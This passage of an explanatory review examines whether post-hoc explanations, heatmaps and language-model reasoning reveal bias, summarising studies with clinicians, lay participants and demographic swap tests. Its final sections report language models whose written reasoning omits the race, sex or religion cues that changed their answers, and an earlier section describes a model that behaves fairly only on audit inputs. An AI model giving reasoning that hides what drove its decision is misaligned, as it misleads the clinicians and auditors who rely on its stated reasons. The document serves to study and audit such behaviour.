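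SHAP falls outside the definition because it provides neither a region nor a rule that should hold there. The bounds therefore don't show how hard it is to check SHAP values, which is a considerable gap because developers use them widely.

Cryptography offers another way to check explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret data. A company could prove that it had computed an explanation correctly from the model it had committed to using, while keeping that model confidential. The method works for a version of LIME on neural networks and random forests. It would rule out a made-up explanation, but a correctly computed one may still be uninformative about other patients.

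### The argument that explanations cannot certify fairness

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes more broadly that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning they can never guarantee that a model applies the same reasoning to every group.

The argument concerns explanation methods that can only submit cases to a model and read the outputs. Suppose a model that treats groups unfairly is replaced with one that behaves the same way for real people but behaves like a fair model on the altered cases the method submits. The method would then produce the same explanations for the replacement as for the fair model, even though the replacement treats real people unfairly.

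If "certify" means a guarantee that can never be wrong, one such pair of models is enough to show that a method cannot provide it. But the proof assumes that the method's test cases differ from the cases the model handles in use. This is often true of LIME and SHAP, which generate artificial combinations of inputs, but it need not be true of every post-hoc method. The first hospital model has only six possible inputs, so an auditor who submits all six sees everything the model can do, and no unfair substitute could give the same six answers as a fair model.

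The survey's definition of fairness also has a problem, because it tests the explanations rather than the model. It requires explanations to follow the same distribution for people who have the same relevant features but belong to different groups. Two models with matching explanations for each person must therefore both pass or both fail, so the proof cannot show that one is fair and the other unfair in this sense. The proof works only if "unfair" refers to how the model treats people, which the definition leaves out.

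Reassuring explanations still don't guarantee fairness if they come from test cases that the model could treat differently from real patients. The same is true of demographic swap tests, which also use altered cases, but not of a group audit of decisions about real patients, because the substitute model has to treat those patients unfairly. The survey accepts that inspecting a model's weights and training data gives stronger guarantees than explanations do, but argues that causal assumptions would still be necessary.

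### Worst cases and trained models

These theorems are worst-case results. They prove that some model would mislead the reader, but a hospital's trained model may be much simpler, so they don't establish whether explanations of that particular model are misleading. Still, we can't assume that a trained model is simple enough to avoid the problem, since Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP little better than guessing at detecting small effects in ordinary trained networks.

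Simplicity also helps only readers who know about it. Every real decision tree has a maximum depth, but a patient who has not been told that depth cannot use it to rule anything out. Even a known limit may be too high to help. In the proof for SHAP, the explanation starts to exclude patterns of scores once there are more patients than the tree has end points. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight end points, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million.

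When the type of model is tightly restricted, explanations can prove a lot about other patients. *XAudit* (2022) studied how many cases an auditor must submit to find out whether a linear model or a decision tree is sensitive to a feature. Counterfactuals were extremely helpful, and explanations significantly reduced the number of cases on average, though not in the worst case. In a linear model with continuous inputs, for example, the smallest change that alters the decision, measured by straight-line distance, changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the nearest counterfactual leaves an input unchanged, that input has no weight for any patient.

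A known limit on what a model can do can also expose a false report. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a lender that claims to use a linear model of income and gender. Suppose its explanations imply that an income above 50,000 leads to acceptance for one gender and rejection for the other. No linear model could do this, because it gives income the same weight for everyone, so the explanations cannot have come from the model the lender described.

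Access to the model helps an auditor even more. The auditor in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's calculation has to wait for people who happen to fall inside a region. If she could submit her own cases, she could draw them all from that region, and about 400 would be enough to estimate an explanation's error to within five percentage points, however few real patients the region covers. She would have to make the cases realistic, and a provider she does not trust could still answer test cases differently from real ones. A copy of the model the hospital runs would prevent that, and she could check its formula directly if the model is readable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that patients who pool their explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that doing so requires an independent auditor with greater access.

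## Do people notice biased reliance when shown explanations?

Proofs about what an explanation rules out assume a reader who draws every valid conclusion from it. A busy doctor may not, and evidence of bias doesn't help if she overlooks it. Researchers have tested whether people notice such evidence by building models with known biases, showing people the explanations and recording whether they object.

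Explanations have a much better record of helping people confirm a fault they already suspect than of revealing one that nobody suspected. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on insurance status can check the SHAP value for insurance in some uninsured patients, but a doctor who suspects nothing has to notice that an explanation looks wrong.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

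Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied both tasks using image models with planted faults. The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified dog breeds. The researchers altered the training images for one category, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty. They added a hospital's text tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background. A model could then learn to recognise the category by this spurious signal while making little use of the bones.

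To check that a model had done so, they took images it had placed in other categories, added the signal and counted how often the prediction changed:

$$\text{Spurious score} = \Pr\left[f(x + \text{signal}) = c \mid f(x) \neq c\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an image without the signal, and *c* is the category that carried the signal in training. A model counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal.

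They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of how alike two images look. Unrelated images score close to zero, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** They gave the spurious model an image with the signal and compared its heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high score means that the heatmap could confirm a suspicion.
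- **Cause for concern:** They gave a spurious and a normal model the same image without the signal and compared the two heatmaps. A high score means that the spurious model's heatmap looks normal and would not alert anyone.
- **False alarm:** They gave both models an image with the signal. A high score means that the normal model's heatmap could lead someone to accuse it wrongly.

The table gives the range of scores across four kinds of heatmap.

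| X-ray and signal | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Hand, blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knee, tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Knee, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |

Someone who suspected that a model relied on the tag could have confirmed it fairly well from these heatmaps, and the results for stripes were similar. Reliance on blur was much harder to confirm, even for someone who knew to look for it. The heatmaps often highlighted the tag even for normal models that ignored it. Guided backpropagation, the heatmap method that showed the tag best, also made spurious and normal models look most alike on images without the tag.

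The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the other three kinds of heatmap they were all below 0.4, so the spurious and normal models produced rather different heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone do not prove this, but it is plausible because a reviewer normally has only one model's heatmaps and would not know what a normal model's heatmaps look like.

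The researchers tested two other types of explanation on the same models. One measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores gave no sign of a problem. The other type ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It revealed the tag only to someone who started from an image with a tag.

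The researchers asked 200 participants whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. The table shows the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
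|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered participants' opinion of the spurious model, but only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it. Heatmaps did poorly, even though the kind participants saw had scored 0.76 for the known tag on dog pictures. A heatmap can therefore score close to the ideal on a computed measure and still not lead people to reject a faulty model.

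### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence of a spurious signal even when people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity scores. In a test with simple shapes, a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, nearly as high as the 1.000 for an ideal heatmap.

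The researchers proposed measuring the evidence by training a second model, a detector, to judge from a single explanation whether the model it explained was spurious. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

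| Images and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3D shapes, small square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

The detector always performed better than chance. With heatmaps of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for images that didn't contain the signal or belong to the category linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

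These results are good evidence that explanations can contain more information than people notice. But a hospital could not easily use this method to discover an unknown fault. The detector learned from 70 models built with the same fault it later had to find, so somebody already had to know what the fault was. Hospital X-rays are also far more varied than pictures of shapes. To find a fault nobody has thought of, a hospital would do better with a tool that proposes possible shortcuts and tests the model for each one.

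### A trial with 457 clinicians

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed information about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, lab results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

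The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw six patients along with model predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of these patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

One planted bias made the model predict a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Anyone who could interpret the heatmaps could see this bias, because they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

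The table shows how far accuracy moved from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, and adding heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them. The confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so it could be due to chance, but a moderate benefit is also possible. Clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions with heatmaps still did much worse than they had with no model.

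Clinicians using the standard model did slightly better with heatmaps, although the intervals overlap a good deal. A hospital that tested explanations only on a model that worked well might conclude that they help clinicians, without learning how little they help when the model is biased.

Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In the age example, the clinician would have to see that the highlighted areas were bone, connect bone density with age, and realise that the model was treating age as if it were pneumonia. A list of features that included "aged 80 or over" would make much of this reasoning unnecessary. The trial tested only heatmaps, so it does not show whether clinicians would have done better with such a list.

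The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. After this trial, relying on that review as the main protection against bias would be hard to justify.

### Gender and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw each applicant's details and a model's prediction, and some also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

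Most of the data came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender for each applicant and made women less likely to repay. One model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university and treated attendance at a women's college as a sign of late payment. Among the applicants shown to participants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

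To measure how fair a participant's decisions were, the researchers calculated

$$\text{Parity} = \frac{\text{share of women the participant expected to repay}}{\text{share of men the participant expected to repay}}$$

A parity of 1 means equal treatment, and the model's own parity was 0.67. The table shows the effect of adding explanations, before participants had received any information about bias.

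| Effect of explanations | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share who disagreed with the model because it was unfair | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both cases, the explanations made participants' own decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people used them to rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants who saw a women's college counting against an applicant wrote that she "didn't go to a good college". Participants still made fairer decisions than the model alone, but by a smaller margin when they had explanations.

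Participants also became more accurate with explanations, by about four points for the gender model and two for the university model. But the researchers measured accuracy against data in which they had made women less likely to repay, so following the biased model could improve a participant's score. Similarly, if a hospital's records understated illness in one group, doctors who followed a biased model more closely could appear to be making better diagnoses.

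After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model was approving women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who had seen the university model also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. Among participants who learned both facts, those with explanations lowered their fairness rating by 0.66, and parity rose by 0.16. Those without explanations lowered their rating by 0.42, and parity did not change significantly.

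Explanations therefore helped people correct a proxy bias once they knew what to look for. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone judged the second ten applicants after the first. The improvement also did little more than undo the harm explanations had caused earlier. Participants who had explanations and both facts had about the same parity as people who had neither.

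In a hospital, the equivalents of these two facts would be the result of a group audit and a list of likely proxies. Reviewers who see explanations without this information may overlook a neighbourhood code or a record of missed appointments, just as these participants overlooked the colleges.

### Explaining one case or the whole model

Each explanation in the lending experiment covered a single prediction. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared local and global explanations of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They trained the model on records collected for COMPAS, a score used in US courts, and included race as an input. They also trained a second version on data they had adjusted to reduce racial bias, and the weight on race changed from 0.177 to −0.036.

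Each of 160 people recruited online saw one version of the model and one style of explanation:

| Style | Type | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Global | How strongly each feature counts, in plus and minus signs |
| Group percentages | Global | How often past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Counterfactual | Local | Which changes to this defendant would reverse the prediction |
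| Similar cases | Local | How often past defendants with the same features had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the others, and the difference was generally larger with local explanations. The clearest contrast was between counterfactuals and feature weights (*p* = 0.02). If the two styles worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence for the other contrasts was weaker (*p* ≈ 0.07).

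A counterfactual explanation has an advantage here because it includes race when race decides the prediction. A list of weights is the same for every defendant, so readers have to work out which defendants are close enough to the threshold for race to matter.

The effect depended on what participants already thought about using race. A third considered it acceptable or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model less fair than the adjusted one. Counterfactuals that mentioned race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already considered its use unfair. Global explanations increased confidence among people who already trusted machine learning to make decisions.

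The experiment also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Race decided the prediction for only about 2% of defendants in the test data, but for a third of those shown to participants. Someone who read six random cases from the test data would have only about a one-in-eight chance of seeing at least one that race decided. Dodge and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a counterfactual can expose bias when a reviewer sees such a case, but reviewers still need a way to find one.

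### Understanding a biased model and trusting it

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that when an explanation made a biased model easier to understand, people trusted the model less, as they should, although the link was modest. The 818 participants, most of whom had little or no experience of machine learning, saw explanations from a loan model whose original version approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test. Each participant considered seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions.

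In the first part of the study, 438 people each used one of six displays, including two kinds of SHAP chart and one from LIME. The researchers tested whether participants could tell what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features had pushed towards each decision. People who understood more tended to trust the model less, with a correlation of −0.28.

Perceived bias accounted for almost all of the link between comprehension and trust. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each extra point of comprehension was associated with about 0.63 fewer points of trust (0.27 × 2.35). After controlling for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant link with trust.

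Three controlled experiments then tested cause and effect. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complicated display for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

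The first two results are encouraging because clearer explanations made people more suspicious of a biased model, and people trusted the fairer model more. The third is a warning to buyers of such software that a vendor could make a biased model look fairer by adding detail to the display, even if users understood the model's individual decisions almost as well as before.

People's opinions of the decisions affected their trust in the model much more than the design of the display did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one. If clinicians react the same way, they may be least likely to question the model's reasons when its flag is correct.

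Kaufman and colleagues also found that people were poor judges of how well they understood the model, with a correlation of only 0.33 between perceived and actual understanding. So although the clinicians Brown and colleagues surveyed liked feature attributions, that is weak evidence that they would notice bias in them.

This study listed sex among a small set of inputs, so it tested whether people recognise a bias that is explicit in the explanation. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex or age. The results give little reason to expect people to recognise a proxy.

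Extra information unrelated to the reasons for a prediction can also reassure people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

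Eighty-three people saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only basic information about the model and each candidate. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's features, and profiles of similar past candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two groups. They were following the model in 89% of their mistakes, compared with 75%. They also reported more trust than the group with basic information (25.3 against 16.8 on the researchers' scale). On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with basic information rated the model's fairness between races at 3.9, while the other two groups both rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias and of bias in general did not differ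 significantly.

In the group with basic information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. The proportion was lower in the groups with more information, and none of the 83 participants worked out what the model was using.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have shown the role of race and gender, so their experiment isn't evidence that SHAP values mislead people. It does show that a hospital should be wary of a long vendor report that covers accuracy and training data but doesn't identify the inputs that drive the predictions.

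### What a true explanation leaves to the reader

A reader who notices a feature's influence still has to decide whether the model should be using it, which an explanation can't show. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding which signals are spurious takes expertise in the subject.

They cite a study of COVID-19 detection by Alex DeGrave and colleagues as one in which explanations did help identify a spurious signal. According to its title, AI for reading chest X-rays "selects shortcuts over signal". Suppose a heatmap from such a model highlights lettering at the edge of an X-ray. This shows that the lettering affected the score, but the heatmap would highlight a patch of diseased lung in the same way. A reader has to know that the lettering, like the word "portable" in Rudin's example, gives no information about the patient's lungs.

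Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a general argument for why a better explanation would not solve this. They describe a chain of two approximations:

$$f \longleftarrow h \longleftarrow g$$

Here *f* is the real phenomenon, such as how a disease produces its symptoms, *h* is the model that approximates it, and *g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers can test the model by comparing its predictions with what happened, and test the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test checks how the disease works, so passing both does not show that the model makes its predictions for the right medical reasons.

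The gap remains even if the model predicts every outcome correctly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. To close it, researchers need outside evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing, as long as researchers compare them with such evidence.

Their argument is about scientific discovery, but it also applies to finding bias. A perfect explanation of the 1990s pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients could see why that was dangerous. Similarly, a large contribution from age was a fault in the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians, but it would be expected in a model of heart disease, even though the two explanations could look exactly alike.

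## Do language models state the demographic reasons for their clinical judgements?

A doctor might notice a biased reason more easily if the model wrote it out. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce a *chain of thought*, a passage of written reasoning that comes before or with the answer. A chain of thought is a local explanation because it gives reasons for one answer about one patient.

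LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation from the model's outputs, but a language model writes its own explanation. It generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected its answer. These reasons don't have to add up to a total as SHAP values do, so the explanation can leave out an influence without the omission being visible.

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To check this for race, they can run a demographic swap test and read the reasoning. If changing the patient's race changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions race, the chain of thought is not faithful.

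### Emergency cases with different patient descriptions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic background. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models occasionally changed their advice on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. For certain groups, some models also recommended more care, especially mental health evaluations, without a medical reason.

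*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, used 500 cases and 23 patient groups. Each model answered four multiple-choice questions: how urgent the case was, which tests to run, where to treat the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as unhoused than when it gave no background. Differences in triage were much smaller. Only two of the nine models showed significant ones, and in one of these the urgency score for Black patients was 2.7% higher.

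*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 cases of bowel and stomach complaints. Mental health referrals also varied most in this study. The odds of a referral were 49% higher for low-income patients and 63% higher for Black unhoused patients than for patients with no stated background.

These tests recorded the models' choices but not their reasons, so they show that how a patient is described can change a model's answer, but not whether its reasoning would mention the description.

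### Random changes in the answers

Swap tests are harder to interpret for language models than for the hospital formula. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give two different answers to exactly the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate at which this happens the *noise floor*:

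$$\text{Noise floor} = \Pr[\text{answer changes} \mid \text{same prompt, new random draw}]$$

An auditor should compare how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated with how often it changes when the patient's identity changes too. For example, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of repeated runs of the same prompt, and in 19.3% when the patient's race or sex also changed. Without the repeated runs, an auditor might have attributed nearly all of the changes in the second group to the patient's identity.

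Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several settings, on 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own. They gave each patient one of eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stated or suggested only by a name, and compared each identity with a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

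The results for opioids were less precise, and for a few comparisons the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. With the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Young and Matthews did not analyse the one-sentence reasons the models gave.

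Random changes should favour each group about equally often. If answers change towards one group much more often than the other, chance is a poor explanation.

### Strengthening a race-linked feature inside a model

A researcher can also change how a model represents a patient without editing the prompt. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, did this with *sparse autoencoders*. As a language model reads a text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and few of these numbers mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a mixture of thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. It can then approximately rebuild the original list:

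$$h \approx Wz + b$$

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers, *z* gives the strength of each feature, and *W* and *b* are learned when the autoencoder is trained. A person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

Ahsan and Wallace used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and recorded how strongly each summary activated each of about 16,000 features. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these strengths whether the patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature in both models responded to phrases such as "African American", and also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but this feature alone ranked a Black patient above a white one 63% of the time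 in the smaller model and 72% in the larger.

To find out whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers took 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The prompt required a line stating the patient's race, then "Yes" or "No", then the reasoning. They repeated the question after strengthening the feature, numbered *r* here:

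$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where *z*max is the strength of the most active feature and α sets the size of the push. The model then continued from the rebuilt list of numbers.

The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. When the researchers strengthened features linked to white patients instead, the share fell by one point in the smaller model and rose by nine in the larger. The prompt had asked for the patient's race, and the line at the top usually gave it as Black, but none of the reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the reasoning for a "Yes" cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

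The size of the rise is probably a poor guide to ordinary use. The feature also responded to words about violence and prison, so strengthening it may have introduced those ideas along with race. Ahsan and Wallace also used 100 other summaries to choose a value of α that produced many "Yes" answers without garbling the text, which favours a large effect. The models gave their answer before their reasoning, so the reasoning could not have led to the answer.

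The effects were smaller when the researchers wrote the patient's race into the notes, as an ordinary swap test would. They measured the change in the log odds of "Yes":

$$\Delta = \left[\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})\right]_{\text{Black}} - \left[\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})\right]_{\text{white}}$$

The difference was statistically significant in all five tests. When the larger model was asked whether a patient was at risk of uterine fibroids, its odds of answering "Yes" were about 67% higher for the Black version of the patient (Δ = 0.51). The smaller model's odds were about 20% higher for gestational hypertension and about 16% higher for cocaine abuse. On a set of pain cases, the smaller model was more likely to give Black patients medication, and the larger model was less likely to.

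Ahsan and Wallace tried to remove the bias by switching off race-linked features. This worked fairly well on an artificial task, in which the smaller model invented stories about patients with cocaine abuse. At first, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut this to 64%, and switching off the feature cut it to 46%. On the more realistic tasks, switching off seven to nine race-linked features changed the log odds of "Yes" by less than 3%. The researchers suggest that the models mix race with clinical concepts in these tasks, so no small set of features contains it. Sparse autoencoders can therefore give an auditor a reason to suspect that a model relies on race, but a hospital could not count on them to remove that reliance.

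### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Ahsan and Wallace already suspected that race was an influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for any influence on a model's decisions that its stated reasoning omits, without being told which influences to look for. They tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. None of these tasks is clinical, but a hospital could use the same method on its own cases.

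The program works as follows:

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes features that might affect a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style.
2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. Another check discards features whose two versions differ in other ways as well.
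3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a feature as grounds for the decision more than 30% of the time, the program drops that feature.
4. The model then decides on both versions of more and more applications. The program again drops a feature if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.
5. A statistical test checks whether the remaining changes favour one version.

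The last step is McNemar's test, which ignores every application that got the same decision twice. If *n*₊ applications succeed only with the feature and *n*₋ succeed only without it, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Suppose the decision changes for 100 applications. If 55 of the changes favour one version and 45 the other, χ² is 1, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. If the split is 70 to 30, χ² is 16, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The test therefore accounts for random changes in a model's answers. Because the program tests many features, it requires stronger evidence for each one.

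The table shows the unstated influences it found in hiring and lending. The effect is the percentage-point difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

| Task | Version the models favoured | Models affected, out of 7 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female applicant | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicant, mostly signalled by name | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
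| Lending | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Lending | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Lending | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Lending | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Lending | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem for the rejected application but was outweighed by good credit for the approved one. Across all the decisions that changed with religion, the reasoning cited religion 12.4% of the time.

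With a 30% threshold, "unstated" includes features that the reasoning sometimes cites. A model can also be biased and still pass, because the program drops any bias that the reasoning cites often. Some of the effects are uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of them include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the direction of a bias may partly reflect other features of the applications, such as women's names appearing alongside certain jobs.

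As a check on the program, one model received instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The program caught 85% of these planted biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it caught. When the model had been told to state a bias openly, the program never reported it.

### Triage by teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before reaching a decision, hoping the group will correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) tested whether such discussion also corrects racial bias. The study used 120 real cases from a US emergency department, with versions of each that differed only in a word such as "Black" or "White".

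Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first judged the case separately, then read some of each other's judgements and revised their own over two rounds, and a final step combined the results. The researchers tried five models and four team structures. In a shared pool, every copy read all the others' judgements. In a ring, each copy read its two neighbours' judgements. In a chain, each read only the judgement of the copy before it, and in a hub, one copy exchanged judgements with the other four.

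The main outcome was the triage level, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (can wait longest). The table shows how many levels more urgent the final decision was, on average, for the Black version of a patient than for the White version.

| Model | Shared pool | Ring | Chain | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
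| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

In all 20 combinations, Black patients got more urgent triage on average. The gaps are small because most pairs got the same level. In Llama's chain, for example, the level differed in 22 of 360 comparisons, and in all 22 the version with a Black patient got the more urgent level.

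Random variation cannot easily explain a split of 22 to 0, but it probably explains many of the differences elsewhere. When copies of Qwen3 judged cases separately, they rated the Black version more urgent 80 times and the White version more urgent 25 times. If random changes were equally common in both directions, they would account for about 50 of these 105 differences, and race for the other 55.

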